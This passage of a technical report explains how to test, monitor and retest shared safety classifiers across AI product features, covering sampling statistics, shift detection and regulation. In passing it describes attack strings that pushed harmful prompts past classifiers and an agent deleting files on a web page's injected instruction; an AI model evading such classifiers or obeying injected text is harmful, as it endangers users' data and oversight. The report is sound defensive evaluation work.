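Na found no benefit from written reasoning in ordinary safety classifiers, but it may help more when the policy is new. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which NVIDIA cites in its documentation, reports a gain of 3% to 4% on custom policies. On SafePyramid, more reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.5 at level 0 but raised a more forgiving measure of agreement by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2. A company could therefore use the slower reasoning mode only for features whose policies have many exceptions.

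### Past decisions in place of written rules

Moderators often learn a policy from earlier decisions, and a classifier can do something similar. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that keeps its policy in a library of labelled cases. It judges a post as follows:

1. A model condenses the post into a short structured description, keeping the riskiest phrases word for word.
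2. A second model turns the description into a list of numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, a person decides.

When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases and don't change either model. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

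| Method | Before the change (%) | After the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a classifier that also looks up examples | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |

CaseLaw's performance barely declined, but about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in its library needed new labels, assuming the changes were spread evenly. Its thresholds also depend on a validation set labelled under the current policy. The company therefore avoids retraining a model but still has to label data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "externalizes policy knowledge rather than removing policy dependence".

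Looking up similar cases does not always help. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general models the ten most similar moderated Bluesky posts for each type of harm, the models flagged too much and did worse than with ten typical posts per type. This may be because the models saw many flagged posts and only ten safe ones, whereas CaseLaw's library contains safe cases that can outweigh the harmful ones. The typical examples were not clearly better than written rules either. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy, and the examples cost nearly three times as much to process.

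A company could still use decided cases to settle what its rules leave open. Two researchers in the Bluesky study reviewed posts that one model had called rude and another safe under the same policy. They agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. More rules might not have helped them, but a few such cases would at least make later decisions consistent.

### Testing each policy

Features with different policies can still share one set of weights if each policy is supplied in the input. The novelist's tool and the children's story writer can run the same model with different instructions, and neither team has to collect a training set. Some errors also become easier to fix. If the classifier blocks murder scenes in crime novels because the policy has no exception for fiction, the feature's team can add one the same day without affecting any other feature.

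A recall figure now describes one model with one policy, so earlier test results do not carry over when the policy changes, even if the weights stay the same. The results for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard show how far performance can fall when the same weights are used with a longer or more intricate policy. NVIDIA itself warns that accuracy may drop on very specific policies.

A company therefore has to test the classifier under each policy and repeat those tests when the weights change. Ten features with ten policies require ten tests. Each test may need little new labeling, because two policies usually agree about most outputs. If a team revises its rules on fictional violence, and 150 of its 1,000 stored outputs contain violence, people need to relabel only those 150. The team still has to rerun the classifier on all 1,000, because a new sentence about violence in the policy may also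 change its verdicts on outputs that contain none.

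## How to measure a shared classifier on a new feature

A team that tests a classifier on its own feature needs labelled outputs, and most of the effort goes into finding enough harmful ones. Recall is calculated only from harmful outputs, so a sample of 10,000 outputs with ten harmful ones gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate but almost no information about recall.

### How many harmful outputs a test needs

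Suppose a classifier misses a share m of harmful outputs, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability that a test with n harmful outputs contains no misses at all is then

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 1% of harmful outputs, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of 300 harmful outputs is 4.9%. A team that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%.

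Few current classifiers could pass this test on all kinds of harm together, since one with 90% recall would miss about 30 of the 300 harmful outputs. The test suits narrow and severe harms, such as an email agent's commands to delete a user's files, where the team wants almost no misses.

For recall in general, the team chooses a margin of error d around the recall r that it expects. At 95% confidence, it needs about this many harmful outputs:

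n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

The table gives the results for several goals and the number of random outputs people would have to label to find that many harmful ones.

| Goal | Harmful outputs needed | Random outputs at a 10% base rate | Random outputs at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1%, if no misses turn up | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Recall near 90%, to within 3 points | 384 | 3,840 | 384,000 |
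| Recall near 90%, to within 5 points | 138 | 1,380 | 138,000 |
| Recall near 80%, to within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 246,000 |

The classifier's 80% recall on the chat assistant was measured on only 100 harmful replies, so its true recall there could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. If the story writer's team measured 72% on 100 harmful stories, they could not tell whether the classifier was really worse on stories. To show with 95% confidence that its recall is above 80%, a classifier has to catch at least 87 of 100 harmful outputs.

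The false-positive rate is much easier to measure. About 1,500 harmless outputs are enough to estimate a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, and almost any sample contains that many.

These formulas assume that the outputs are independent, but one determined user may produce a dozen harmful outputs of the same kind, and the classifier may miss them all for the same reason. If each user contributes k harmful outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on outputs from one user, a sample of n harmful outputs is about as informative as n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With eight outputs from each of 48 users and a correlation of 0.3, the 384 outputs are only about as informative as 124 independent ones. The team can avoid much of this loss by limiting how many outputs it takes from each user.

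Labelling errors do even more damage when harm is rare. In the document search tool, 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless outputs as harmful, they add 999 false cases to the 100 real ones. The classifier flags only about ten of the false cases, so its measured recall is about 9% instead of 90%. A second person should therefore check every output that the first labels harmful, which takes little time compared with the original labelling.

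### Sampling by score

Labeling only the outputs that the classifier flags is the quickest way to find harmful ones, but it measures precision and not recall, because any harmful outputs the classifier missed go unlabeled. In the worked example at the start, 80 of the flagged replies were harmful. With those same labels, recall would be 80% if the 875 replies that passed included 20 harmful ones, but 29% if they included 200.

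A team can instead sort all the outputs into bands by score and label a larger share of the bands where harm is more likely. Each labelled output then stands for several others. Its weight is the number of outputs in its band divided by the number that people labelled there. Here is an invented result for the document search tool:

| Score band | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful outputs found | Weight | Estimated harmful outputs |
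|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 1,089 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 94,911 | 2,000 | 0 | 47.5 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 8 + 0), or 92%, close to the true 90%. Without the weights, the estimate would have been 90 / 92, or 98%, because the team labelled every output the classifier flagged but only a few of those it passed.

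The estimate needed 4,089 labels instead of 100,000, but it is much less certain than it looks. By the same calculation as for 300 outputs without a miss, finding nothing harmful in 2,000 low-scoring outputs only shows that the harmful share there is probably below 0.15%. The low band could still contain 142 harmful outputs, which would lower recall to 38%. If the sample had contained just one harmful output, the recall estimate would have dropped from 92% to 62%. To show with 95% confidence that the low band contains at most ten harmful outputs, people would have to label about 28,000 of its outputs and find none harmful.

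Sampling by score therefore works well when most misses score just below the threshold, but poorly when the classifier is confidently wrong. Confident errors are likely in a new feature, as the results on agent records showed. To look for them, the team can run a different classifier or a large general model on the same outputs, put those that it flags but the shared classifier scored low into a separate band, and label many of them.

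In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a second classifier caught many of the harmful prompts that the first one missed. Attackers' software had added strings of characters to 49 harmful prompts until a small classifier scored them as safe, and Llama Guard 3 still flagged 37 of them. The other 12 got past both, so a team testing a new feature also needs a random sample of the outputs that both models pass.

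### Letting a model do the labelling

A large model can also replace some of the human labellers. OpenAI used one to test the safety filters of ChatGPT Images 2.0, its image generator. A grader model judged each image ten times, and the images that it found by consensus to break the policy became the reference set. OpenAI then defined four measures on that set:

- the share that the filter on images caught
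- the share that the filter on prompts caught
- the share that only the prompt filter caught
- the share that at least one of the two caught, which equals the first share plus the third

The third measure is useful to a company with a shared classifier because it shows how much protection a feature's own filter adds.

The grader's mistakes can make recall look too high. Suppose a feature produces 100 harmful images and the classifier catches 80, so its true recall is 80%. If the grader labels 78 of those 80 as harmful, but only 10 of the 20 that the classifier missed, the measured recall is 78 / 88, or 89%. Having the grader judge each image ten times reduces random errors, but a grader that misapplies a rule is likely to do so every time. A team can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the images that the grader labelled harmless.

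### Written test cases

When real examples are too rare, a team can create test examples. The story writer's team might write 50 requests for stories in which children enjoy something dangerous, such as hiding in a freezer. Having the feature's generator answer these requests is better than writing the stories by hand, because the classifier is then tested on text in the generator's style. People still have to label the answers, because some will be refusals or harmless stories.

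Written test cases can cover harms that a random sample would almost never include. They also let the team make controlled comparisons, for instance by pairing each dangerous story with a similar one in which an adult warns the children. But they cover only the harms the team thought of, and usually in a more obvious form than real users would produce. If the writers can see the classifier's verdicts and keep only the cases it misses, measured recall will be too low.

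An artificial set also has an artificial mix of harms, so its overall recall is a poor guide to recall on the live feature. The team can measure recall separately for each kind of harm and weight the results by the live feature's mix of harms, as in the example of the hobby chemists' assistant. This corrects the mix but not the style of the cases. The team still has to measure precision and the base rate on real outputs.

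### Running the classifier silently

Before a feature launches, a company can let employees or invited users try it while the classifier scores every output and blocks nothing, much as DoorDash first ran its image service. The company learns how often the classifier would interrupt people, how long it takes to return a verdict, and what scores it gives the feature's outputs. It can also take the samples for labelling from these outputs.

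Invited users may behave better than the public, so the measured base rate is likely to be too low and the rarest harms may not appear. Employees told to break the feature have the opposite effect. A silent run also cannot show how people react to blocks. Once blocking starts, some will rephrase a request until the output passes, so the classifier will face attempts that were absent from the silent run. Since the classifier blocks nothing during a silent run, the company needs another safeguard for the outputs that testers see.

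*When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers whether offline tests, which use a fixed set of examples, can replace live experiments for changes to AI features at the music service Spotify. They can, but only under strong assumptions that noise makes hard to verify and that can stop holding over time. In one example, an offline test appeared to explain 24% of the variation in live results when the true figure was 60%. The paper is about product quality, where every user provides some data. Live results would be even noisier for rare harms.

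### Detecting a shift from the scores

The classifier produces a score for every output, so a program can look for changes in the scores without any labels. Leong tested a monitor of this kind, which works as follows:

1. It stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference.
2. It keeps a window of the same number of recent scores.
3. After each new score, it calculates D, the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores at or below any given value.
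4. It raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit.

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. To set the limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and chose a value that 97% of those maximums did not exceed.

The main experiment covered Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small classifiers trained on WildGuard's data. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased attacks, prompts in Singlish (the English-based creole of Singapore) or known jailbreaks. All 800 streams set off an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

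These figures are weak evidence that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all of the old ones were harmless, so a perfectly accurate classifier would also have set off the alarm by giving the new prompts high scores. Leong points out that the experiment measures a constructed change in scores. On 22 attacks that had fooled the small classifier DeBERTa, its scores were close to those for harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

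The monitor also raises false alarms on varied but harmless text. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of ordinary questions, conversations, code and creative writing. A company that pooled the scores from all its features would probably get many false alarms, so each feature should have its own reference scores and limit.

Small changes are also hard to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the stream was of the new kind. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. Even 4% is far above the base rate of harm in the document search tool, where harm could become ten times as common and still make up only 1% of outputs.

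### Adjusting to a shift without new labels

Leong also tested what a system could do after an alarm. Conformal prediction gives the classifier a way to abstain when its scores do not support a clear verdict:

1. For each labelled example from the old setting, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find a value q that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
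3. For a new text, make the same calculation for "safe" and for "unsafe", and keep each label whose number is at most q.
4. Act on the verdict if exactly one label remains. Otherwise abstain, so that a person or another model can decide.

If the old and new texts come from the same distribution, coverage, the share of new texts whose correct label is among those kept, will be at least 90%. A shift in the distribution can break this guarantee, so after an alarm the system gives more weight in step 2 to old examples that resemble the new texts. It trains a simple model to tell old texts from new ones using the classifier's internal numbers, then weights each old example by the model's odds that it is "new", limited to between 0.1 and 10.

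The weighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Each text had 768 to 4,096 internal numbers, and with only a few hundred examples the simple model could separate old from new perfectly, so it gave every old example the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, q hardly changed. Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5% on paraphrased attacks, and the weighting added only 1.5 points.

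The failure is easy to overlook because equal weights normally indicate that the old and new data are alike. Compressing the internal numbers to 32 per text before training the simple model restored much of the coverage on known jailbreaks, raising it from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this measurement on the other kinds of shift.

High coverage alone does not make the system useful. If step 3 keeps both labels for every text, coverage is 100%, but the system never reaches a verdict. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so the recovered coverage may have required a lot of review work. The labelled examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels differed as well as the texts. The weighting was not designed to correct for a difference in labels. A team should therefore not treat this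 method as a substitute for labels from its own feature.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Sometimes nobody may read a feature's outputs, because a contract or privacy policy forbids it. For this case, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained a second model to predict whether a safety classifier's verdict is right. The three work at Microsoft. Their correctness model receives a text x and the classifier's verdict ŷ, and estimates

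c(x, ŷ) = P(the true label is ŷ | x, ŷ)

The correctness model learns from public datasets with known labels. Faulkner and colleagues ran each safety classifier on 13 such datasets and recorded which verdicts were right. They then trained the correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until each dataset had served as the test. They tried several kinds of correctness model, including GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, a smaller fine-tuned language model, and a small network that took an embedding of the text as input.

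The table shows how often each kind correctly judged whether a verdict was right, averaged over the 13 datasets. The second column is the classifier's accuracy, which is also the score a program would get by trusting every verdict.

| Safety classifier | Trust every verdict (%) | Best version with GPT-5.4 (%) | Best fine-tuned model (%) | Network on embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 58 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
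| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68 | 78.9 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 70.3 |

The gains are large, but they may only mean that GPT-5.4 is a better safety classifier. When there are only two labels, calling a verdict wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. A model that correctly judges whether Granite Guardian is right 84% of the time could therefore replace Granite Guardian and be right 84% of the time. This also fits the smaller gains for the two stronger classifiers. A company that can afford to run such a model on every output might do better to use it as the safety classifier.

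The datasets also differ from an ordinary feature's data. The three classifiers missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful items on average, and four of the datasets consist of indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions to an AI system in other text. When one of those four was used for testing, three similar ones remained in the training data. A feature that writes children's stories might have no similar public dataset. The experiments tested classifiers on inputs, so they do not show how well the method would work on outputs.

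The method is harder to use when harm is rare. In the document search tool, the classifier's verdicts are correct 99% of the time, because nearly all outputs are harmless and the classifier passes nearly all of those. A correctness model that is right 84% of the time would cast doubt on thousands of correct verdicts. On OpenOrca, a dataset of harmless prompts, GPT-5.4 brought no gain for Granite Guardian.

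Faulkner and colleagues warn against using the correctness models' predictions to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy. The best expected calibration error was about 0.21, so an average of the predicted probabilities could be wrong by as much as 21 percentage points. The predictions were better at ranking verdicts by trustworthiness. With the best models, keeping only the highest-ranked verdicts retained between 37.5% and 52.0% of them at an error rate of 15%, and between 23.8% and 36.1% at an error rate of 10%.

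A stricter version hides the text even from the correctness model. It removes personal data, converts the embedding into 3,072 zeros and ones, and adds noise. At an error rate of 10%, this version could accept 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the verdicts of the other two.

If a team is allowed to read its outputs, the ranking is more useful for choosing which ones to label. The team can treat the least trustworthy verdicts as a separate band and weight the results, as it would when sampling by score.

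### One image classifier for many platforms

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card (a description of a model's training, tests and limits) for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations. Each organisation has its own users and kinds of images, so sharing the classifier among them resembles sharing one classifier among many features at a single company.

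A platform that adopts the classifier cannot easily build its own test set. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a platform can neither collect them nor write test cases. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse in the United States. A platform can measure precision by reviewing what the classifier flags, but it depends largely on OpenAI's figures for recall.

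The card reports offline and online tests separately. ROOST, a launch partner that provides free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. Rarity alone can cause such a gap, as the document search tool's low precision illustrated.

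OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would raise 48% fewer flags but catch about as many abusive images. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

A comparison of this kind gets around part of the problem with labelling only flagged items. If two classifiers run on the same traffic, the unknown total of abusive images cancels out:

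recall of A / recall of B = abusive images found by A / abusive images found by B

OpenAI's estimate suggests that the two tools have about the same recall on these uploads. It doesn't show whether that recall is 50% or 95%, or how the tools compare on AI-generated images.

Three companies tested the classifier before the release. Their results, which Newsroom America also reports, measure different things:

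| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images | Precision among the highest scores |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to this penalty |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of image |

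The 72% and one-in-four figures do not show that the classifier worked better at fal, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a reviewer might confirm an image without banning the account. A fourth platform could not predict its own precision from either figure.

Recall also varied with the race of the children in the images. Rodriguez and colleagues report from the card that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A platform's overall recall therefore depends on the racial mix of the children in the abusive images it receives. If recall were 87% for every other group, overall recall would be about 84% on a platform where a tenth of the abusive images show Black children, and about 74% where half do. Even on the first platform, despite its high overall recall, the classifier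 would miss nearly four in ten abusive images of Black children.

OpenAI requires adopters to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST adds that the card shows weaker results for the youngest children and has no results for video. ROOST recommends using the card to set thresholds and plan how many reviewers a platform needs. A platform with many young users would have to consider a lower threshold and more reviewers.

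### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch cover only the users and requests that a feature had at the time. After launch, a company can monitor the share of outputs the classifier flags, the distribution of its scores, and user complaints, although complaints seldom reveal harmful outputs the classifier missed.

The share of flagged outputs may barely change when recall falls. Suppose the classifier's recall in the document search tool falls from 90% to 50%. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 1,049 instead of 1,089, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the false-positive rate also rises from 1% to 1.04%, the number of flags does not change. Average confidence may also stay high after a failure, as it did in the experiments with noisy embeddings.

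To find misses directly, people have to keep labelling a random sample of the outputs the classifier passes, which is slow when harm is rare. After recall drops to 50%, about one passed output in 2,000 is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 before. A team that labels 500 passed outputs a week would need 12 weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. One miss would be weak evidence of the drop, because the team would have had a 45% chance of finding at least one at the old recall. The team can find misses faster by also labelling outputs on which a second classifier disagrees, provided it keeps these separate from the random sample or weights them.

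A company should also count the outputs for which the classifier gave no verdict. Some classifiers write out their reasoning first and can reach their token limit before they answer. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per answer, and none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that replaces missing scores with a default value can hide these failures. OpenAI's o3 model needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts, but about 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with an attack attached. A team that checked its limit only on harmless text could therefore lose verdicts mainly on harmful text.

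Sending a few known harmful outputs through the live system every day can reveal such faults within hours, along with a wrong threshold or a block that does not take effect. Because the team chose those outputs in advance, the classifier may catch all of them and still miss a new kind of harm.

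## Which changes call for a new test

Labelling takes so much work that a company with ten features cannot repeat every test after every change. It could instead test only what a change has put in doubt, as a compromise between fully testing each feature and trusting a general classifier until something goes wrong.

### Three positions

Apple comes closest to testing every feature. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple assessed the general models behind its AI features and "each feature that uses the models prior to deployment". People then attacked the features by hand to find risks specific to each locale, and Apple added language-specific training data to its guardrail models. Those guardrails intercept harmful prompts, so this is an example of testing whole features, not retesting an output classifier.

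A classifier can fail on a new feature without warning, which is the best argument for full testing. Qwen3Guard, for example, failed on agent records even though its confidence scores stayed high. A team that skips the test has to predict how the classifier will behave on text it has not seen, and no theory makes such predictions reliable. A full test also catches differences that nobody thought to list. But when harmful outputs are rare, measuring recall on a random sample can take hundreds of thousands of labels. If a company labels that many outputs for a tool that suggests document titles, it will have fewer reviewers left for an agent that deletes files.

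Meta sets limits on the use of Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier. It optimised the model for English and expects developers to test other languages themselves. The model does not support AI-generated images, and to judge a reply it also needs the user's message. Developers of general classifiers still sometimes make further testing sound unnecessary. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for two versions of Llama Guard 3, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* recommends it for safety classification in language-model applications generally.

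"Drop-in" therefore describes how easily the software fits, not how accurate it is. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower on responses than the model it replaces.

There is a reasonable case for launching before testing, because tests before launch miss much of what real users do, and in many features a single harmful output does little damage. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), warns that red teaming alone does not guarantee safety after deployment, and recommends constant monitoring in addition to earlier tests. Waiting for something to go wrong works only if somebody notices, and complaints seldom reveal the harmful outputs a classifier missed.

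Product regulators commonly scale testing to the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites the EU's official guide to its product rules, under which a manufacturer who substantially changes a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. The FAA gives partial credit for reused components on the same principle. This approach lets people spend their labelling time where the old evidence no longer applies.

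The weakness is that somebody has to judge what a change affects. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to another, which monitors patients afterwards. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system may then get worse, although nobody has changed it, because its makers validated it on the old scores. A safety classifier can get worse in the same way when another team replaces the generator or the search program that feeds it.

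Proportionate testing is still the best of the three policies. The losses in the experiments on form and policy were too large to rely on complaints to reveal them, but when only the base rate changes, little more than arithmetic is needed. To guard against bad judgment, the company should assume that a result no longer holds whenever its staff are unsure whether it does, and should label at least a small random sample of outputs from every new feature.

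### What each change invalidates

The table assumes that the company has kept its labelled outputs, with the prompts and scores.

| Change | Earlier results that stop counting | Smallest test that replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Precision, F1, calibration and the threshold | Label a few hundred flagged outputs and recalculate the threshold |
| Users or language | Recall, false-positive rate and precision for the new group | Label outputs from that group, with enough harmful ones to measure recall in each new language |
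| Input form | Recall, false-positive rate, calibration and the threshold | For added context, run the old labelled outputs with it, count the changed verdicts, and label a sample of new outputs. For a new kind of output, such as commands, run a full test |
| Generator | Recall, false-positive rate and precision | Send the stored prompts to the new generator and label its replies |
| Policy | Every error rate measured under the old policy | Relabel the outputs that the new rules could affect, then run the classifier on all of them |
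| Action on a flag | The threshold and the test of the blocking code | Recalculate the threshold from the new costs and send known harmful outputs through the live system |
| Update of the classifier | Every accuracy result and threshold, in every feature | Run the new version on each feature's stored outputs |

A team seldom knows for certain that only the base rate has changed, but labelling flagged outputs provides a partial check. When harm is rare,

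false-positive rate ≈ share of outputs flagged × share of flags that are wrong

In the document search tool, the classifier flags 1.089% of outputs and about 92% of those flags are wrong, so it wrongly flags about 1% of outputs, as expected. This check doesn't measure recall, but a result of 2% would mean that the harmless outputs differ in kind from the old ones, and the team would have to treat the change as one of users or form.

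Changing what happens when an output is flagged requires no new labels at first, because the classifier still gives every output the same score. Replacing a warning with a block makes each false flag more harmful, but the team can use the stored scores to choose a new threshold. Some users will rephrase their requests after being blocked, so the team should label a fresh sample a few weeks later.

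After updating the classifier, the team should compare the old and new versions on each stored output. Suppose the old version caught 80 of 100 harmful stories and the new one catches 70, including five the old one missed but not fifteen the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven among the 20 stories on which they differ would occur only about 4% of the time. If the recalls of 80% and 70% came from two separate samples of 100 stories, a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The comparison is fair only if engineers kept the stored stories out of the new version's training data.

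Each update should also be compared with the results of the last full test, not just with those of the previous version. Five updates could each lower recall by two points, a drop small enough to be mistaken for noise, and together lower it by ten.

Several rows often apply at once, and one test can cover them all. A feature with new users, a new form and a new policy needs one labelled sample of its own outputs, judged under its own policy, in exactly the form that the classifier will receive. Testing each change separately could mislead the team, because a classifier might handle fiction under the general policy and chat replies under the children's policy but still fail on children's fiction.

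### Severe harm needs more evidence

The smallest test is enough only where a miss does little damage. To see how much more a severe harm justifies, let q be the probability that a change has lowered recall, Δ the size of the drop, N the number of outputs before anyone would otherwise notice, b the base rate and c the cost of a miss. Without a test, the company should expect to lose

q × Δ × N × b × c

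Suppose there is a 10% chance that recall has fallen by 40 points, and that the drop would go unnoticed for 100,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful. The expected number of extra misses is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100,000 × 0.001 = 4. If preventing one miss is worth labelling 100 outputs, a test is worth up to 400 labels. If a miss would wipe out a customer's files, and preventing it is worth 10,000 labels, the test is worth up to 40,000.

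These are upper limits because they assume the test would detect the drop. The value of q is also a guess, though the experiments give some guidance. It should be much higher for a move from chat to commands than for a minor update to the generator.

Severity also affects when the test has to happen. A team can measure a mild harm during the first weeks of use. If the harm is irreversible, putting a price on each miss is hard to defend, and the company should not launch the feature or change until the classifier has passed.

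### What the company can reuse in each feature

The next table applies these rules to the chat assistant and the three features that the company wants to add.

| Feature | May be reused | Must be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | All results, until one of the changes above occurs | Misses in a regular random sample of passed replies |
| Document search tool | Weights, verdict format, and the labelled chat replies as a first check | Effect of the retrieved passages on verdicts; false-positive rate and precision on real answers; recall on written test cases |
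| Children's story writer | Verdict format, and the weights if the classifier can apply the children's policy | Recall on stories for each kind of harm, and the false-positive rate |
| Email agent | Weights and verdict format for the text of emails; no accuracy results for commands | Recall and false-positive rate for emails and commands separately; whether a flag really stops a command |

The document search tool needs the least work. Its team can have the search program fetch passages for the old chat prompts, then run the classifier on the labelled replies with and without those passages. If few verdicts change, the old recall is a fair first estimate of recall on the new tool. The exception for quoted sources still needs separate test cases, such as a document that contains dangerous instructions. If these tests go well, the company could launch the tool with warnings instead of blocks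 and collect more labels from real use.

The story writer needs a full test before launch because its users are children, and general hazard categories may not cover the harms that matter most to them. Meta lists 14 categories for Llama Guard, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. A story about children who enjoy hiding in an old freezer fits none of them, because the self-harm category covers only intentional acts. Meta lets developers write their own categories, so the team could add one for dangerous acts that a child might imitate.

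No published score would cover an added category such as dangerous games. In *Llama Guard 3 8B*, for example, Meta tested the earlier model on the same list of hazards it had used to align that model. If the shared classifier has poor recall on dangerous games, the team will need an extra layer or its own classifier, even if the shared one detects hate speech well.

A moderate sample is enough to test the classifier on the agent's emails, since they resemble chat replies. The company should treat the classifier as untested on the agent's commands. Meta's category for code interpreters gives denial-of-service attacks and attempts to gain extra privileges as examples. A command to delete a customer's folder because of an instruction on a web page is neither, and it may look like routine tidying. The test therefore has to give the classifier the source of each instruction and the state of the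 files. For deletions, the company should require the classifier to catch something like 300 harmful cases without a miss. A specialised classifier will probably do better here. Until one passes, the agent can ask the user to confirm every deletion.

### How the law treats change

Lawmakers and regulators face the same choice between retesting everything and trusting old results. The UK requires a new risk assessment before a significant change, and the EU requires a new assessment after certain unforeseen changes. The US medical-device regulator lets manufacturers agree on changes with it in advance.

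#### The UK Online Safety Act

In Britain, Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires a provider whose users can share content with one another to carry out a further assessment of the risk of illegal content before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". Search services have the same duty under *Illegal content risk assessment duties*. Providers of a new service have three months after launch to complete the first assessment, according to *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act.

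A classifier is part of how a service operates, so replacing it or sharply raising its threshold could well count as a significant change. The provider would then have to assess the risk, and recall measured on the service itself would be good evidence. But the duty to assess the service does not prescribe a test of any one component.

Many generative features are still outside the Act. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the law covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that do neither. This is why Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the separate Grok app in the same way. The research centre CREATe also attributes this difference to the Act's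 focus on search and user-to-user services.

The Act would therefore probably cover the document search tool if it searched the live web, and the story writer if families could share stories with other users. An assessment of illegal content would still not address a story about a freezer, because that story is legal. CREATe notes that the Act also includes duties about content harmful to children.

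The scope may soon widen. A consultation that runs until 26 January 2027 covers image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, as the email agent does. The government plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027.

Ofcom is also moving towards recommending detection tools by type. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced a new code and changes to four others. Among other measures, Ofcom recommends that relevant providers use technology to find previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. Matching against a database of known images cannot do this, so in practice providers will need classifiers.

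#### The EU AI Act

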